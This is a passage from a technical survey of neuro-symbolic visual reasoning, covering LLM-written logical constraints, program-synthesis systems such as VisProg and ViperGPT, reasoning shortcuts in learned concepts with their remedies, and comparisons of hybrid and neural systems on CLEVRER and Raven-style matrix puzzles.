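On two older collections of problems, gpt-oss-120b's score depended heavily on the source of the text. It scored 0.963 on logic puzzles whose descriptions had been generated from formulas and 0.324 on combinatorial problems gathered from many sources. Traffic codes were written for people, so they may be more like the second collection.

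Bortolotti and colleagues then put the generated formulas to work in a semantic probabilistic layer, which excludes forbidden combinations. They used the best settings and compared each classifier with one that had the expert's formula. For gpt-oss-120b:

- It produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas allowed exactly the same combinations as the expert's.
- The classifiers' F1 was on average less than 0.03 below that of the classifiers with expert formulas.
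- On ROAD-R, F1 fell by 0.09, from 0.31 to 0.22. This formula allowed some forbidden combinations and excluded some valid ones.

Some or all of the F1 drop on ROAD-R may have a cause other than the formula. F1 also fell by 0.09 on a task with abstract shapes and by 0.08 on a task with 100 kinds of object, and the formula was exactly right on both. Formulas that allow the same combinations impose the same rule, so those losses must come from something else, such as how the software compiled the formula or variation between training runs.

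Formulas that allowed too many combinations did little harm. For the Warcraft maps, gpt-oss-120b's formula allowed 1.75 times as many as the expert's, but F1 fell by only 0.03, probably because the network learned from the labels to avoid the extra ones. Formulas that are too strict are more dangerous. The smallest of the three models in this part of the test, with 8 billion parameters, wrote one that allowed only 2% of the valid combinations, and F1 fell by 0.11. That model produced no usable classifier on seven of the 18 tasks, and a model with 32 billion parameters failed on six.

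### Writing a program for each question

The formulas above stay the same for every image, but a user's questions change. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which uses a language model to write a new program for each question, so it doesn't require training a question parser as NS-VQA did. The program calls detectors and other vision models as functions. Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 questions by hand and showed up to 24 of them to GPT-3 as examples for writing programs for new questions.

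One of their questions asks whether the small truck is to the left or to the right of the people wearing helmets. GPT-3 writes the program without access to the image. In VisProg's notation, it would look roughly like this:

```
BOX0 = Loc(image=IMAGE, object='people wearing helmets')
LEFT = CropLeft(image=IMAGE, box=BOX0)
BOX1 = Loc(image=LEFT, object='small truck')
N = Count(box=BOX1)
RESULT = Eval("'left' if {N} > 0 else 'right'")
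```

Loc is a detector that accepts any short description. It finds the people, the program cuts out the part of the image to their left, and Loc searches that part for a small truck. The program answers "left" if Loc finds one and "right" if it doesn't, without ever looking for a truck on the right. If Loc misses a truck on the left, the program therefore gives a confident wrong answer. The ASP street rule has the same weakness.

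In *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), a language model writes ordinary Python. One example question is how many muffins each child in a photo can have if they share fairly. The program finds 8 muffins and 2 children and computes 8 // 2 = 4, where // divides and drops any remainder. If the detector missed one muffin, the answer would be 3, and if it missed both children, the program would crash with a division by zero.

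The simplest way to judge these programs is to compare them with the vision models they call:

| System and test | With programs | Vision model alone |
|---|---|---|
| VisProg, questions about photos (GQA) | 50.5% | 47.8% |
| ViperGPT, questions about photos (GQA) | 48.1% | 44.7% |
| ViperGPT, finding a described object (RefCOCO) | 72.0% | 55.0% |

The gain was large for finding objects but only about three points for answering questions. The two GQA rows can't be compared because they use different sets of questions. VisProg's result combines five runs by majority vote, and a single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, almost the same as the vision model alone. Models trained specifically for these tasks scored much higher at the time, up to 72.1% on GQA and 94.0% on RefCOCO.

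Every step leaves a visible result, so people can trace an error to its source. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 examples for each of their tasks. On GQA, wrong programs were the most common cause of failure and affected 16% of the examples. On a task that compares two photos, the weak point was the model that answered questions about each photo, and they estimated that a better one could raise accuracy by up to 24%.

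A program error does more damage when one program is used for a whole task. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports a test in which ViperGPT used either GPT-4o or CodeLlama-13B to write a program for adding handwritten digits. GPT-4o's program was correct, but CodeLlama-13B's had a logical mistake, and accuracy fell to almost 0% because every image went through the same faulty steps.

### Later program-writing systems

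In *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, rather than relying on a few examples in the prompt. The programs answer questions about sets of objects, such as which soda on a shelf has the least sugar. During training, the system ran each part of a program and compared the objects it selected with those that the correct program selected. If one part picked five objects and the correct part picked only four of those five, it earned 4/5 of the credit. A mostly correct program could therefore earn partial credit even if its final answer was wrong.

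On set questions about real photos, this system answered 89.9% correctly, compared with 29.8% for ViperGPT and 35.1% for a neural model ten times larger that answered directly. The comparison favours the new system because Cheng and colleagues chose the questions to suit its language of operations, as with NS-VQA on CLEVR, and trained it on 80,000 examples with correct programs. Its program matched the correct one in 91.2% of cases, only 1.3 points above its share of right answers, which leaves surprisingly little room for detector errors on real photos.

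In *VisualCoding* (2026), a language model writes one program for a whole family of tasks, improves it by running it on labelled examples, and then freezes it. A person could check this program for errors once, whereas ViperGPT writes a new program for every question.

In the strongest recent systems, a coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run code over many steps, decides what to do after each result. *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives such an agent commands for outlining objects, estimating depth and rebuilding a scene in 3D. The commands store each object's name, position and size in a 3D scene graph, so the agent can later look up the distance or direction between two objects. But the language model gives the final answer, so no rule forces that answer to agree with the measurements.

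On MMSI-Bench, which asks spatial questions about several photos of one scene, the system scored 74.1% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 11.2 points more than the same agent without the tools. GPT-6 scored 71.0% on its own. The tools helped the weaker open model Qwen3.8-27B slightly more, adding 13.9 points. On a video test, they added 20.5 points for Qwen and 9.6 for Gemini.

The main errors have changed since VisProg. Gong and colleagues examined SpatialClaw, an earlier agent of the same kind, and found that its tools rarely failed. More often, the language model misread a correct measurement, for instance by reversing the direction of a rotation, or ignored it and judged from the image instead. The commands in Gong and colleagues' own system therefore return each number with a plain sentence stating which object is where and from whose point of view.

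Giving a model tools does not always help. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) compares DeepEyes, a model trained to inspect images with tools, with a general model without tools. DeepEyes did better on one test of 3D reasoning and worse on another. *Explain Before You Answer*, a survey of more than 260 papers by Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025), traces a shift from language models that call separate vision tools towards vision-language models that handle both vision and reasoning.

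### Where the vocabulary comes from

The concepts in a rule need detectors, whoever supplies the rule. Popper's users list the allowed concepts in advance, and auto-nesy-bench gives the language model a complete list. ViperGPT's vocabulary is open, because its detector accepts any short noun phrase and the language model picks the words. A language model can also write the functions. *DeSpatial* (2026) describes VADAR, a 2025 system that writes its own library of Python functions for spatial questions.

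For a fixed list of concepts, the main cost is labelling. Object-centric networks reduce it by learning from unlabelled images too. The network of Tiwari and colleagues has ten "slots", each a list of numbers. The slots compete for parts of the image until each one describes a single object or stays empty. Each slot has separate sections for shape, colour, size and material. The network learns in two ways:

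- On every image, it has to redraw the picture from the slots. This needs no labels, and it pushes the slots to capture what the objects look like.
- On the few labelled images, it also has to name each object's properties correctly. A matching algorithm first pairs each slot with the labelled object it fits best.

Without the labels, nothing would tie a section of a slot to the word "colour". Tiwari and colleagues trained the network on 70,000 CLEVR images and varied how many had labels:

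| Images with labels | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (700) | 88.1% | 83.6% | 71.4% | 21.8% |
| 15% (10,500) | 97.4% | 94.1% | 84.1% | 78.7% |
| 100% (70,000) | 98.8% | 96.8% | 93.1% | 91.4% |

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. Guessing would get half of the sizes and materials right and 12.5% of the colours, so 21.8% for colour is not much better. The 700 images also contain between 2,100 and 7,000 objects, each with its own labels.

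In the follow-up paper, Tiwari and colleagues let the network move capacity from concepts it had learned well to those it had learned less well. They also built one version on DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained on a huge collection of images. This version recognised 36.7% of colours with 1% of the labels and 75.4% with 5%.

They then connected it to a differentiable rule learner and tested the combined system on CLEVR-Hans3. With labels on 5% of the images (450), it reached 97.0% on the test images, about the same as αILP with full labels. With 1% labeled, it averaged 71.2%, but results varied widely between runs (±18 points). Most of the reduction in labels seems to come from DINOv2, since the version that used a small network trained from scratch got only 72.5% with 15% of the labels.

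Photos of skin lesions were harder. Tiwari and colleagues used the first network and several others to learn rules such as "melanoma on the back", which needs both the diagnosis and the body part. With labels on half the images or fewer, every network scored close to zero on this rule, even though some were right about the diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The difficulty was identifying the body part, which the team's own network never got right more than about half the time.

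Relations need definitions too, and Shindo and colleagues get theirs from a mix of language models and experience. In GRAIL, a language model first writes a general function for a relation such as left_of. A small network then learns its own version, v, which turns the relative position of two objects into a score between 0 and 1:

left_of(a, b) = v((x(a) − x(b)) / W, (y(a) − y(b)) / H)

W and H are the width and height of the scene. Training rewards the network for doing well in the game and penalises it for straying from the language model's version, with a penalty that can fade over time. Without the penalty, the network could swap the meanings of "left" and "right" and still play well, because the game score does not determine what the words mean. In Kangaroo, the learned left_of came to require that both objects be on the same platform, a condition nobody had given it. In simplified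 versions of the games, with the enemies removed for training, GRAIL matched or beat agents with hand-written relations.

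## Do the learned concepts mean what their names say?

Learned concepts often don't match their names if the network learned them only from final answers. This mismatch is called a reasoning shortcut, in which wrong concepts still give the right answers in training.

### Counting the shortcuts

Take the rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and suppose that every image clearly shows one of four situations. These three networks all lead to the right decision every time:

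| The image shows | Intended network reports | Swapping network reports | Merging network reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian only | Red light only | Red light only |
| Red light only | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Red light only |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light only |

The merging network's red_light output also fires for pedestrians, and its pedestrian output never fires. Collecting more images would not reveal this mismatch, because the network's decisions are right for every possible image.

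There are many more networks like this. When the street is empty, the network must output "neither", the only combination that lets the car go. In each of the other three situations, it can output any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible readings of the images, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this count into a general formula. Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the decision that the rule derives from a combination. A reading α passes if

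β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that pass, minus one for the intended reading. It grows very fast as concepts are added. If the car also needs a green light to go, there are eight combinations of three concepts and seven of them lead to "stop", so 7⁷, or 823,543, readings pass.

The count falls to one if each concept has its own network and each network receives only its own part of the scene, such as the crossing or the traffic light. Each network can then fire correctly, do the opposite, always fire or never fire, which makes 16 pairs. An empty street must lead to "go", so neither network may fire there, which leaves only "correct" and "never" for each. A pedestrian with no red light must lead to "stop", and the red-light network does not fire on that image, so the pedestrian network has to. The same argument applies to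 the red light, so only the intended pair remains.

### What breaks when the rule changes

A shortcut does no harm as long as the car keeps the same rule and drives on similar roads. Marconato and colleagues show what happens when someone reuses the concepts with a new rule for emergencies:

emergency ∧ ¬pedestrian ⇒ go

Suppose an ambulance with the merging network approaches a person in the road. The network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, and the reasoner deduces that the ambulance may proceed. With the swapping network, the ambulance would also drive at a lone pedestrian, and it would wait at a red light on an empty street. The new rule is sensible and the deduction is valid, but "pedestrian" in the rule no longer refers to pedestrians.

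Some problems appear even without a new rule. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the system gives a red light as the reason. Engineers might formally verify that the car always stops when the pedestrian output fires, but this doesn't show that the car stops for people if that output never fires for them. And if a team later trains the same network to recognise stop signs, which also lead to "stop", the network may not distinguish them from red lights.

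### The four causes

The formula depends on the rules (β), the combinations g that occur in the training data, the training loss (which determines what counts as passing) and the readings α that the network can learn. Changing any of them can add or remove shortcuts.

The street rule gives the same decision in three situations. Marconato and colleagues contrast an "or" rule like this with Y = 2C₁ + C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are 0 or 1. The second rule gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so a network that always gets the answer right must also have the concepts right.

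Even with a separate network for each concept, the training data can leave a concept unlearned. Suppose that people in the recordings only cross while the light is red. The pedestrian network can then fit the data without ever detecting a pedestrian, because the red light is enough to predict every stop. The error would appear only when someone crosses at a green light.

All 27 readings score perfectly if the loss depends only on decisions, but some might not if the loss has an extra term. Suppose a system learns to read digits from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. A term that makes the system redraw each image from its reading would penalise this, because the system would have to draw both a 5 and a 2 from the reading "4".

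In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on digit addition with every pair of digits in the training data, and kept only those that had learned the sums almost perfectly. When one network read both digits together, shortcuts affected 96.7% of the DeepProbLog systems, 82.9% of those trained with the Semantic Loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks. When the same network read each digit separately, none of the systems had a shortcut.

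### When theory rules shortcuts out

The simplest guarantee that a network learns the intended concepts applies when each answer follows from exactly one combination of concepts. The street rule can never meet this condition. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that whenever the condition isn't met, an unrestricted network can have no errors in its answers but arbitrarily large errors in its concepts.

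Weaker rules are sufficient if the same network must read each object separately, such as the two digits in a sum. Wang and colleagues studied such tasks under the condition that, when all the objects are the same, changing them all to another value always changes the answer. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all give different answers. A task that asks only whether two binary digits differ does not, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 give the same answer. If a task with k objects meets the condition, the concept error is at most the k-th root of the answer error, up to a constant factor. With two digits, a network that gets 1% of the sums wrong could therefore misread around 10% of the digits, so a low concept error is guaranteed only when the answers are very accurate.

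According to another theorem, if the count includes no shortcuts, a network with the best possible training score on unlimited data must have learned the right concepts. This holds for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, because splitting probability between two concept combinations with different answers always makes these systems less certain of the answer. The theorem also assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. The first assumption fails when, for example, a lorry hides half of a traffic light.

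### Symmetries in the rules

Swapping the names "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the street rule unchanged. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to such symmetries. They mostly consider readings that give each output a different name, a narrower class than the 27 above. This excludes readings that merge two concepts under one name, so by their count the street rule has one shortcut, the swap.

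They prove that a set of rules can be free of shortcuts only if every swap of two names breaks at least one rule. But a set of rules can pass this test and still allow shortcuts. Their counterexample has the same structure as a traffic light that repeats green, amber, red. If the only rule is that the colours follow this order, swapping any two of them breaks it. Yet a network could read green as amber, amber as red and red as green, and still satisfy the rule.

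A full check has to consider every alternative reading of the concepts, so Takemura and colleagues use answer set programming (ASP). Their program contains the rules and excludes the intended reading, and the solver searches for another reading that satisfies the rules. If it finds none, there is no shortcut of this kind. No known method can do this check quickly for every set of rules, but the solver took about half a second or less on each of eight tasks.

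When the rules allow several readings, a few labels are sometimes enough to identify the right one. Suppose four images show the digits 0 to 3, once each, and the rules require only that the first and fourth add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. Eight readings satisfy these rules. Labelling the first image as 0 fixes the fourth as 3 and leaves two readings, and labelling the second image then fixes the third.

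Real driving rules allow far more alternative interpretations of the concepts. For BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images with 21 concepts, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 alternatives. Takemura and colleagues used a handful of made-up examples, and the real data would probably rule out some of these alternatives. They then removed the shortcuts by adding constraints, each of which fixes one output to its intended meaning. BDD-OIA needed 21 constraints, one for each concept, so the repair amounted to specifying every concept by hand.

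Their method failed on a similar driving task, SDD-OIA, even after 100 rounds. They connect this with the general difficulty of finding the smallest repair. That can't be the whole explanation, since fixing all 21 outputs one by one would leave no alternative. The cause is probably in the software or in how they encoded the task.

### How trained networks do

The eight tasks come from rsbench, a 2024 suite of tests for shortcuts that covers digit arithmetic, patterns of coloured shapes and driving. The suite includes a tool that estimates, before any training, how many shortcuts a task has, assuming the network reads each object separately.

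One rsbench task, MNIST-EvenOdd, shows how large the gap between answers and concepts can get. It is digit addition with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in the training data, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. A network can read every even digit as an odd one and vice versa without getting a sum wrong, since 4 + 8 and 9 + 3, for example, both make 12. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested a version of this task with networks that read each digit separately. The table gives F1 scores in percent, first for the sums and then for the digits:

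| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Redrawing the images | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Labels for some digits | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

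The entropy term rewards a network for using all the digits about equally often. Without additions such as this term, the digit scores are near zero, far below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing, because the networks had learned consistent but wrong names for the digits. Two of these systems scored above 98% on the sums, so someone who checked only the sums would have had no reason to suspect them.

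BDD-OIA is less clear-cut. Its images have labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and for the 21 concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog with and without the concept labels, and compared it with CBM-AUC, a neural model that learns from concept labels but has no logical rules:

| System | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
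| With the entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. Without them, the network output the same combination of concepts for every image in some categories, much like the merging network in the street example. Even with the labels, the concept score was only about 60, so ordinary mistakes and poor labels must account for much of the remaining error. The labels for turning left were especially bad, with many relevant concepts wrongly marked as absent. The theory of shortcuts describes networks with near-perfect answers, and a score of 71 is far from that.

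CBM-AUC also did better on both measures than DeepProbLog with concept labels. On this test, the labels mattered more for the concepts than the logical rules did.

### What the remedies cost

In the street example, it's possible to calculate how many of the 27 readings each remedy leaves:

| Remedy | Readings left | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for both concepts in all three "stop" situations | 1 | People have to label every combination |
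| A second task, emergency driving | 4 | Suitable recordings and another rule |
| Redrawing the image from the concepts | 6 | A second network; hard for real scenes |
| A labelled prototype of each concept | 1, if images of each concept cluster | A few labelled examples |
| Reporting uncertainty | 27 | Several networks, or a more complex one |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. For each of the three "stop" situations that people label, the number of possible readings falls by a factor of three. But a network with enough freedom could fit the labelled combinations and still misread the others, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. Builders can reduce the labelling work by restricting the network or by having a large pretrained model write the labels, though such models get some basic concepts wrong.

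**A second task** can rule out wrong readings of the concepts if its rule separates concepts that the first rule merges. Suppose recordings from an ambulance show the same four situations, and on emergency calls it stops only for pedestrians. Only a red light without a pedestrian leads to "stop" in normal driving and "go" in an emergency. Four readings remain, and all of them get the pedestrian right. They differ only in whether they report a red light when there is also a pedestrian, which doesn't change the decision under either rule.

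The choice of task affects whether a model learns the intended digits. For the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, Marconato and colleagues show that also asking which digit is larger still allows a wrong reading (4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4, 2 as 1). They recommend asking for the product instead of the larger digit and state that this leaves only the intended reading, but swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products. Asking for the sum, the product and the larger digit would leave only the intended reading. In the 2023 experiments, which used other digit pairs, DeepProbLog's score for the digits was 0% when it learned only sums, 37.6% when it learned only products and 99.8% when it learned both.

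**Redrawing the image**, usually called reconstruction, forces the network to give different situations different names. This rules out the merging network but not the swapping one, since a system can draw a pedestrian from the name "red light" if it always uses that name for pedestrians. This is why reconstruction alone did nothing for the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd. Redrawing a dashcam image is also much harder than redrawing a digit, because the system first has to separate the pedestrian from the background.

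**Prototypes** use a few labelled images as fixed reference points. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turn each labelled image into a vector and average the vectors for each concept to get its prototype. The probability that a new image shows concept c depends on how close its vector z is to each prototype:

P(c) = exp(−d(z, c)) / Σ exp(−d(z, c′)), summed over all competing concepts c′

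Here d is the squared distance, so an image with d = 1 to "red" and d = 3 to "green" gets an 88% probability of red. The labelled images shape the vectors throughout training, so the logical rules can't easily pull the concepts away from the labels.

With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4% to 96%. On a task with coloured shapes, it rose from 25% to 94%. But training the network on the same labelled images beforehand, with over 150 altered copies, reached 91% on the shapes, so most of the gain there came from the labels. The method also needs an example of nearly every concept. On the shapes task, leaving out one concept reduced the score to 65%, and leaving out two reduced it to 42%.

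The result on BDD-OIA was much weaker. With 126 labelled images, or 2,646 yes-or-no labels, the concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the scores varied so much between runs (±0.13 and ±0.15) that the difference could be chance. Plain DeepProbLog's score of 0.08 here is far below the 39.4% in the earlier experiment, so the two sets of results can't be compared. Collapse, the share of possible concept values that the network never outputs, improved more clearly, falling from 0.82 to 0.35. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one example per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence, but only if the images of each concept form a separate cluster, which is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for "obstacle" in city traffic.

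**Reporting uncertainty** leaves the shortcuts in place but makes them visible. The bears method trains five to ten networks and rewards them for solving the task in different ways. If a picture shows only a pedestrian, half of the networks might output "pedestrian only" and half "red light only". Averaging them gives each output a probability of 50%, while the probability of "stop" remains 100% because both outputs lead to it. Under the emergency rule, a single network that merges the two concepts would output with full confidence that there is no pedestrian in front of the ambulance. The average would give a 50% chance of a pedestrian, so a cautious controller would stop.

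A newer method, NeSyDM, trains one network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues, its confidence estimates and its concept accuracy on unfamiliar images are as good as or better than those of bears. Either method can reduce the amount of labelling needed, because people can label only the concepts the system is least certain about. But agreement between networks proves little, because they can all make the same mistake.

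Renaming the concepts after training is sometimes possible. A few labelled images would show that the swapping network's two outputs have each other's names, and exchanging the names would fix it. Renaming can't repair the merging network, because none of its outputs distinguishes a pedestrian from a red light.

### When the system learns the rules too

If a system learns the rules along with the concepts, errors in one can cancel errors in the other. For example, a network's pedestrian output might fire only when nobody is there, while the learned rule is "stop if not pedestrian, or if red_light". Someone reading that rule would probably notice the problem, but other combinations would look reasonable. These joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and concept labels are a weaker remedy for them, since the system can learn accurate concepts and still learn the wrong rule. Popper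 avoided this problem on the CLEVR-like scenes because its detector had already learned from concept labels.

Large pretrained models may avoid some shortcuts because matching huge numbers of images with captions probably requires them to distinguish colours, shapes and common objects. But Stein and colleagues found in 2025 that when language models produce both the concepts and the program for a task, the concepts sometimes score well despite being badly grounded.

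## Do hybrids reason better about images than purely neural systems?

Hybrids have beaten neural networks on several tests of visual reasoning, but a better neural design later overtook them on the best-known of these tests. Hybrids still lead, mostly on tests with very little training data or with scenes unlike those in training. On CLEVR, NS-VQA led the best neural system by less than a percentage point, so harder tests that require a system to work out causes, predict events or discover a rule provide more useful evidence.

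### Cause and prediction in video

A CLEVR question is about a still picture. Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, put the same kinds of shapes into 20,000 five-second videos, in which they slide across a table and collide. The videos come with four types of question:

- Descriptive, such as how many metal objects are moving when the video ends.
- Explanatory, such as which earlier event was responsible for a collision.
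- Predictive, about what happens next. The simulation ran for two seconds longer than the video, which supplies the right answer.
- Counterfactual, such as which collisions would happen without the grey object.

The last three types are multiple choice, and a system has to judge every option correctly to get the question right. Random guessing answers about 10% of the counterfactual questions correctly.

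For this test, Yi and colleagues built NS-DR, a hybrid that keeps the three parts of NS-VQA and adds a physics network. This network has learned how the shapes move and collide, and it predicts how they will move after the video ends or how they would have moved if one were removed. The programs then run on a list of objects and collisions.

To decide whether the cube would hit the red object if the grey one were gone, NS-DR predicts the motion without the grey object, lists the predicted collisions, and checks whether one of them involves the cube and the red object.

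The table compares NS-DR with a version of the neural system MAC, with DCL, a later hybrid from *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021), and with the neural model Aloe. Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, introduced Aloe and collected these scores, which are percentages of questions answered correctly:

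| System | Labels besides the answers | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (neural) | Object outlines and properties | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR (hybrid) | Outlines, properties, programs | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
| DCL (hybrid) | Programs | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
| Aloe (neural) | None | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |

In 2019 the hybrid was far ahead on every question about causes. Its weak point was a learned part, the physics network, which has to answer counterfactual questions by predicting a sequence of collisions that never took place. Yi and colleagues concluded that this network needed to be more accurate over long periods.

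Aloe uses no symbolic logic. One network, trained without labels, splits each frame into objects and represents each object as a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then processes the objects from all frames together with the words of the question. During training, the transformer also has to fill in objects that the designers hide from it.

Aloe's win is little evidence about the effect of scale, because the model has only about 15 million parameters. Like the hybrids, it also uses a list of objects. When Ding and colleagues replaced that list with ordinary image features, the model's counterfactual score fell from 75.6% to 32.4%, below both hybrids.

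Which design needs less data depends on the kind of data one counts. NS-DR needed only 4,000 labelled frames and 1,000 annotated programs, but these take a lot of work to produce. Aloe needed a large number of question-answer pairs, which are easy to generate in a simulated world. When trained on half of the pairs, Aloe answered 37% of the counterfactual questions correctly, slightly fewer than NS-DR.

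Ding and colleagues then ran Aloe, without redesigning it, on ACRE, a test of causal inference. Six pictures show objects on a machine that lights up if at least one object is a "Blicket". The system has to decide whether a new combination would light the machine, or whether the pictures don't give enough evidence to tell. In a version where the number of lit machines differed between training and test, Aloe scored 93.9% and the hybrid NS-OPT 67.4%. Aloe's lead was largest (94.5% against 16.1%) when another object could always explain the light, so the pictures didn't show whether a given object was a Blicket. NS-OPT did better than Aloe (88.4% against 71.2%) when the answer required combining evidence from several pictures.

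### Small video-language models on the same test

Vision-language models come to CLEVRER with general training rather than a design made for it. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) trained four small ones with rewards for correct answers and tested them on 105 counterfactual questions. It then repeated the test with the video withheld. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

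| Model | With the video | Without the video |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | +19.0 | +20.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | +4.8 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.9 | +15.2 |
| Gemma | +22.9 | +5.7 |

Only Gemma's gain clearly depended on the video. The other models improved at least as much without it, so they had probably learned the answer format and which answers tend to be right. The 8-billion-parameter model ended at 41.9% with the video, close to NS-DR's 2019 score, though on a different selection of questions.

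Making such models write out their reasoning has not reliably helped. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) trained small video models to write a chain of steps that point to objects in the video. These models judged 87.0% of the options correctly. Compared with a model trained only on final answers, they did better on descriptive questions, about as well on explanatory ones, and worse on predictive and counterfactual ones. When the training mixed several styles of chain, accuracy was 73.9%, against 90.6% for the same model without chains. These scores are per option, so they look better than those in the first table. If errors were independent, a model that judged 87% of options correctly would get all four options of a question right only 57% of the time.

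These reasoning chains are explicit, but they aren't executed. NS-DR gets its answer by running a program, whereas a language model can write a sound chain and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it.

### Matrix puzzles

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test designed for humans. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of patterns with the bottom-right cell missing, and the test-taker must infer how the patterns change across rows and columns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) calls the test the canonical measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. RAVEN is a computer-generated version with eight possible answers per puzzle.

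Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, describe what the best-known hybrids for such puzzles received in advance:

- PrAE estimates how likely each attribute value is in each panel and runs logic on those probabilities. It needs labels for the rule behind each training puzzle.
- ALANS works out the rules by algebra, so it needs no rule labels, but it still relies on a fixed way of dividing a panel into parts.
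- NVSA does its reasoning with long vectors that stand for symbols, which makes the computation cheaper.

All three need someone to specify the attributes or rules in advance. As with NS-VQA on CLEVR, this suits a test generated from a fixed list of attributes and rules.

Neural networks also had an unfair advantage. Some scored higher than people on RAVEN, but Hu and colleagues found that a network given only the eight answer choices, without the puzzle, did almost as well as the best systems. The wrong answers in RAVEN were variations on the right one, so the right answer was the option that had the most in common with the others. On PGM, another matrix test, networks with near-perfect scores did little better than chance when the test puzzles used attributes or values held back from training.

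Eren and colleagues tried to keep the logic while building in less beforehand. Their system first learns, without labels, to split images into objects by redrawing them. It then turns each object's features into a string of 0s and 1s, which layers of small lookup tables process. The first layer compares two objects bit by bit. Each table has four entries, one for each combination of two bits, so it can learn to output 1 when the bits match. Later tables combine the results, and the system picks the candidate answer whose final string contains the most 1s. The first layer mainly passes on how two objects differ, not what they are, so a relation such as "same" should carry over to objects that were not in training.

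They compared it with neural rivals, the strongest of which also split images into objects:

| Test | Logic network | Best neural rival |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different, 5 of 100 objects in training | 98.6% | 88.0% |
| Same or different, 2 of 100 objects in training | 85.3% | 66.5% |
| Complete a set of three, 5 of 100 objects in training | 84.4% | 86.4% |
| Complete a set of three, 4 of 100 objects in training | 72.1% | 65.6% |
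| Find the rotated object, 100 training examples | 92.6% | 79.2% |
| Harder version with two objects per panel, 100 training examples | 77.5% | 82.3% |
| Matrix with one rule, familiar shapes | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Matrix with one rule, new shapes | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Matrix with three rules, new shapes | 70.4% | 78.3% |

The logic network did best in the most extreme cases, with only a few objects or examples to learn from. On the matrices it lost every comparison with the two strongest rivals, and with one rule its accuracy also dropped more on new shapes (10.6 points against 7.3). Eren and colleagues point out that its reasoning stage needs about 400 times less computation than the best rival's. But every image first goes through the network that finds the objects, which takes about 50 times as much computation as the rival's reasoning stage, so the total saving is about 2%.

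Its logic is also hard to read because the bits have no names, so no table contains a statement like "the colours match". To find out what the system had learned, Eren and colleagues had to train another classifier on its internal bits. That classifier identified the direction of a puzzle's rule 86% of the time. In PrAE, a person can read the attributes by name.

### Finding a rule that separates two sets of pictures

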